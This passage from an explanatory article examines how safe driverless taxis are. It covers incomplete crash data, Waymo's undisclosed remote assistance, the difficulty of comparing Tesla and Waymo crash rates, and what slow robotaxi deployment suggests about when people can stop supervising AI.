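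The Verge (2026) reported that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and that such delays rarely appear in federal crash data. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that blocking a fire truck or driving against traffic is a safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. This seems right, because a two-minute delay can kill a patient who is nowhere near the car.

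In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction zones, although the Arizona Daily Star found no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix in the federal data. The pause shows that a service can lose part of its operating domain after launch even when the number of cities it serves stays the same.

Koopman expects people to go on judging driverless cars one incident at a time. He told a reader of his newsletter that this may not be the best approach "on a purely utilitarian basis", but that society will demand it. Judging the cars by total injuries can lead to a different decision. A city that wants fewer injuries next year should probably welcome Waymo, but a parent whose child takes the bus can reasonably object to its software.

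### What companies disclose about remote help

Waymo says remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning, and that its cars use it to get more information in challenging or uncommon situations. It also says an independent audit found that its programme follows industry best practice. Its safety page does not give how many requests the cars make per mile, how long they wait for an answer, or how often the advice is wrong.

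Federal crash reports don't fill this gap. Teoh and colleagues found that the form has one category for a remote person, whether that person was steering the car or only giving it guidance. In the driverless crashes they studied, Cruise's reports listed a remote operator or assistant, while Waymo's listed nobody, although it is known to use remote assistants. Taken literally, the entries would mean that only Cruise's cars had human help.

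A crash counts whether or not a remote worker advised the car beforehand, so the crash rates describe the car and its remote workers together. If Waymo's cars needed half as much help as last year, that would be strong evidence of better software, but the crash rates might not change. Outsiders can see that the service has few injuries, but they can't see how much of the difficult driving still depends on people.

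### Why Tesla's record is hard to compare

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, about nine years after Elon Musk predicted that a Tesla would drive itself across the country by the end of 2017. The first cars had an employee in the front passenger seat. In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* described Tesla as still testing driverless vehicles.

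Tesla's crash rate is hard to compare with Waymo's, partly because companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles. IIHS says that Waymo is the only company to volunteer its driverless mileage, so outsiders have to estimate Tesla's. Someone who guesses one million miles when the true figure is two million will calculate a crash rate twice the true one.

An employee in the car can also lower the crash rate by stopping the car just before a collision. A low rate could therefore mean that the software is good or that the employee is alert. Waymo's published rate includes only miles with no human driver in the car.

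Small differences in what counts as a crash can change whether Waymo's cars look safer than human drivers. The IIHS sample includes 372 incidents involving Waymos with no human driver, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is 80 per cent above the human rate of 4.06. After Teoh and colleagues removed the incidents that nobody would normally report, Waymo's rate was 68 per cent below the human rate.

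The reporting rules also changed on 16 June 2025, less than a week before Tesla's service began. NHTSA raised the amount of damage that makes a minor incident reportable, so Waymo's earlier reports include scrapes that Tesla would not have had to report. This change would make Tesla look safer in a raw comparison, though an employee who causes extra minor incidents by braking suddenly could make it look less safe.

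Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data make it impossible to judge companies' safety claims by a common standard. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its miles by month and place, and to say whether anyone was supervising the car. Researchers could then compare Tesla and Waymo on the same kinds of street over the same months. Without those figures, neither Waymo's record nor the lack of a comparable record for Tesla is evidence of whether Tesla's cars are safe.

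### What late cars say about other AI

Driverless taxis arrived years later than most of the famous forecasts had predicted, and some people see this as a warning about AI in general. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, drew lessons from them in a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article. She argued that automation replaces human errors in operation with human errors in coding, that AI systems fail in ways that are hard to predict, and that maintaining an AI system is as important as building it.

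Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites her point about coding and a similar one from the law professor Matthew Wansley, who says driverless cars will make errors that human drivers would not. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian after stopping is a clear example, because most human drivers who had just hit someone would get out and look before moving the car.

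Waymo's record supports part of Cummings's argument. Its cars still make strange mistakes, and the freeway pause shows that maintenance continues long after launch. But Waymo's injury rate is far below the human rate, so its software errors have caused fewer injuries than the human errors they replaced. A fault in shared software can affect every car, but so can a repair, whereas one driver's lesson from a near miss doesn't help anyone else.

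The main objection to using cars as a guide is that they are an unusual AI product. A mistake in traffic can kill someone within a second. A user can delete a chatbot's bad paragraph, and a programmer can often find a fault in its code before anyone runs it. A company could therefore sell a writing assistant years before an equally capable driving system was ready.

Hardware and regulation also slow the spread of driverless cars. A software company can offer a new model to millions of people in a day, but a taxi company has to buy cars, fit them with sensors, and find places to charge and clean them. In Philadelphia, Waymo began in the summer of 2025 with specialists driving the cars by hand. It started automated tests in December, with a specialist behind the wheel. Seven months later it was still testing, and it planned to carry its own employees before any members of the public. It also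 needed the state's approval, and some members of the city council wanted the tests stopped. City Journal says driverless taxis remain illegal in New York mainly because of concern about drivers' jobs.

Some of the delay in places like these is weak evidence of what the software can do. But regulation doesn't explain the missed forecasts for 2020, because Arizona and California already allowed testing and most companies still had no car ready to drive without a human. Regulation better explains why a working service has reached only some cities than why it took so long to build one.

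The harm that errors can do is also a reason to expect delays in other fields. This reason applies much more to AI that moves money, prescribes drugs or controls a power station without a person checking each step than to AI that drafts an email for someone to check. As with driverless taxis, developers would need to show that rare failures are rare enough, and a successful demonstration would be little evidence of that.

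Self-driving cars are therefore a better guide to when people can stop supervising AI than to when AI will become useful. Even the best-informed forecasters give very wide ranges for when supervision can end. Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that it would "easily be 5 years (or perhaps 25 years)" before self-driving technology matured. Three years later, Waymo was providing half a million rides a week but had not driven far enough to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths.
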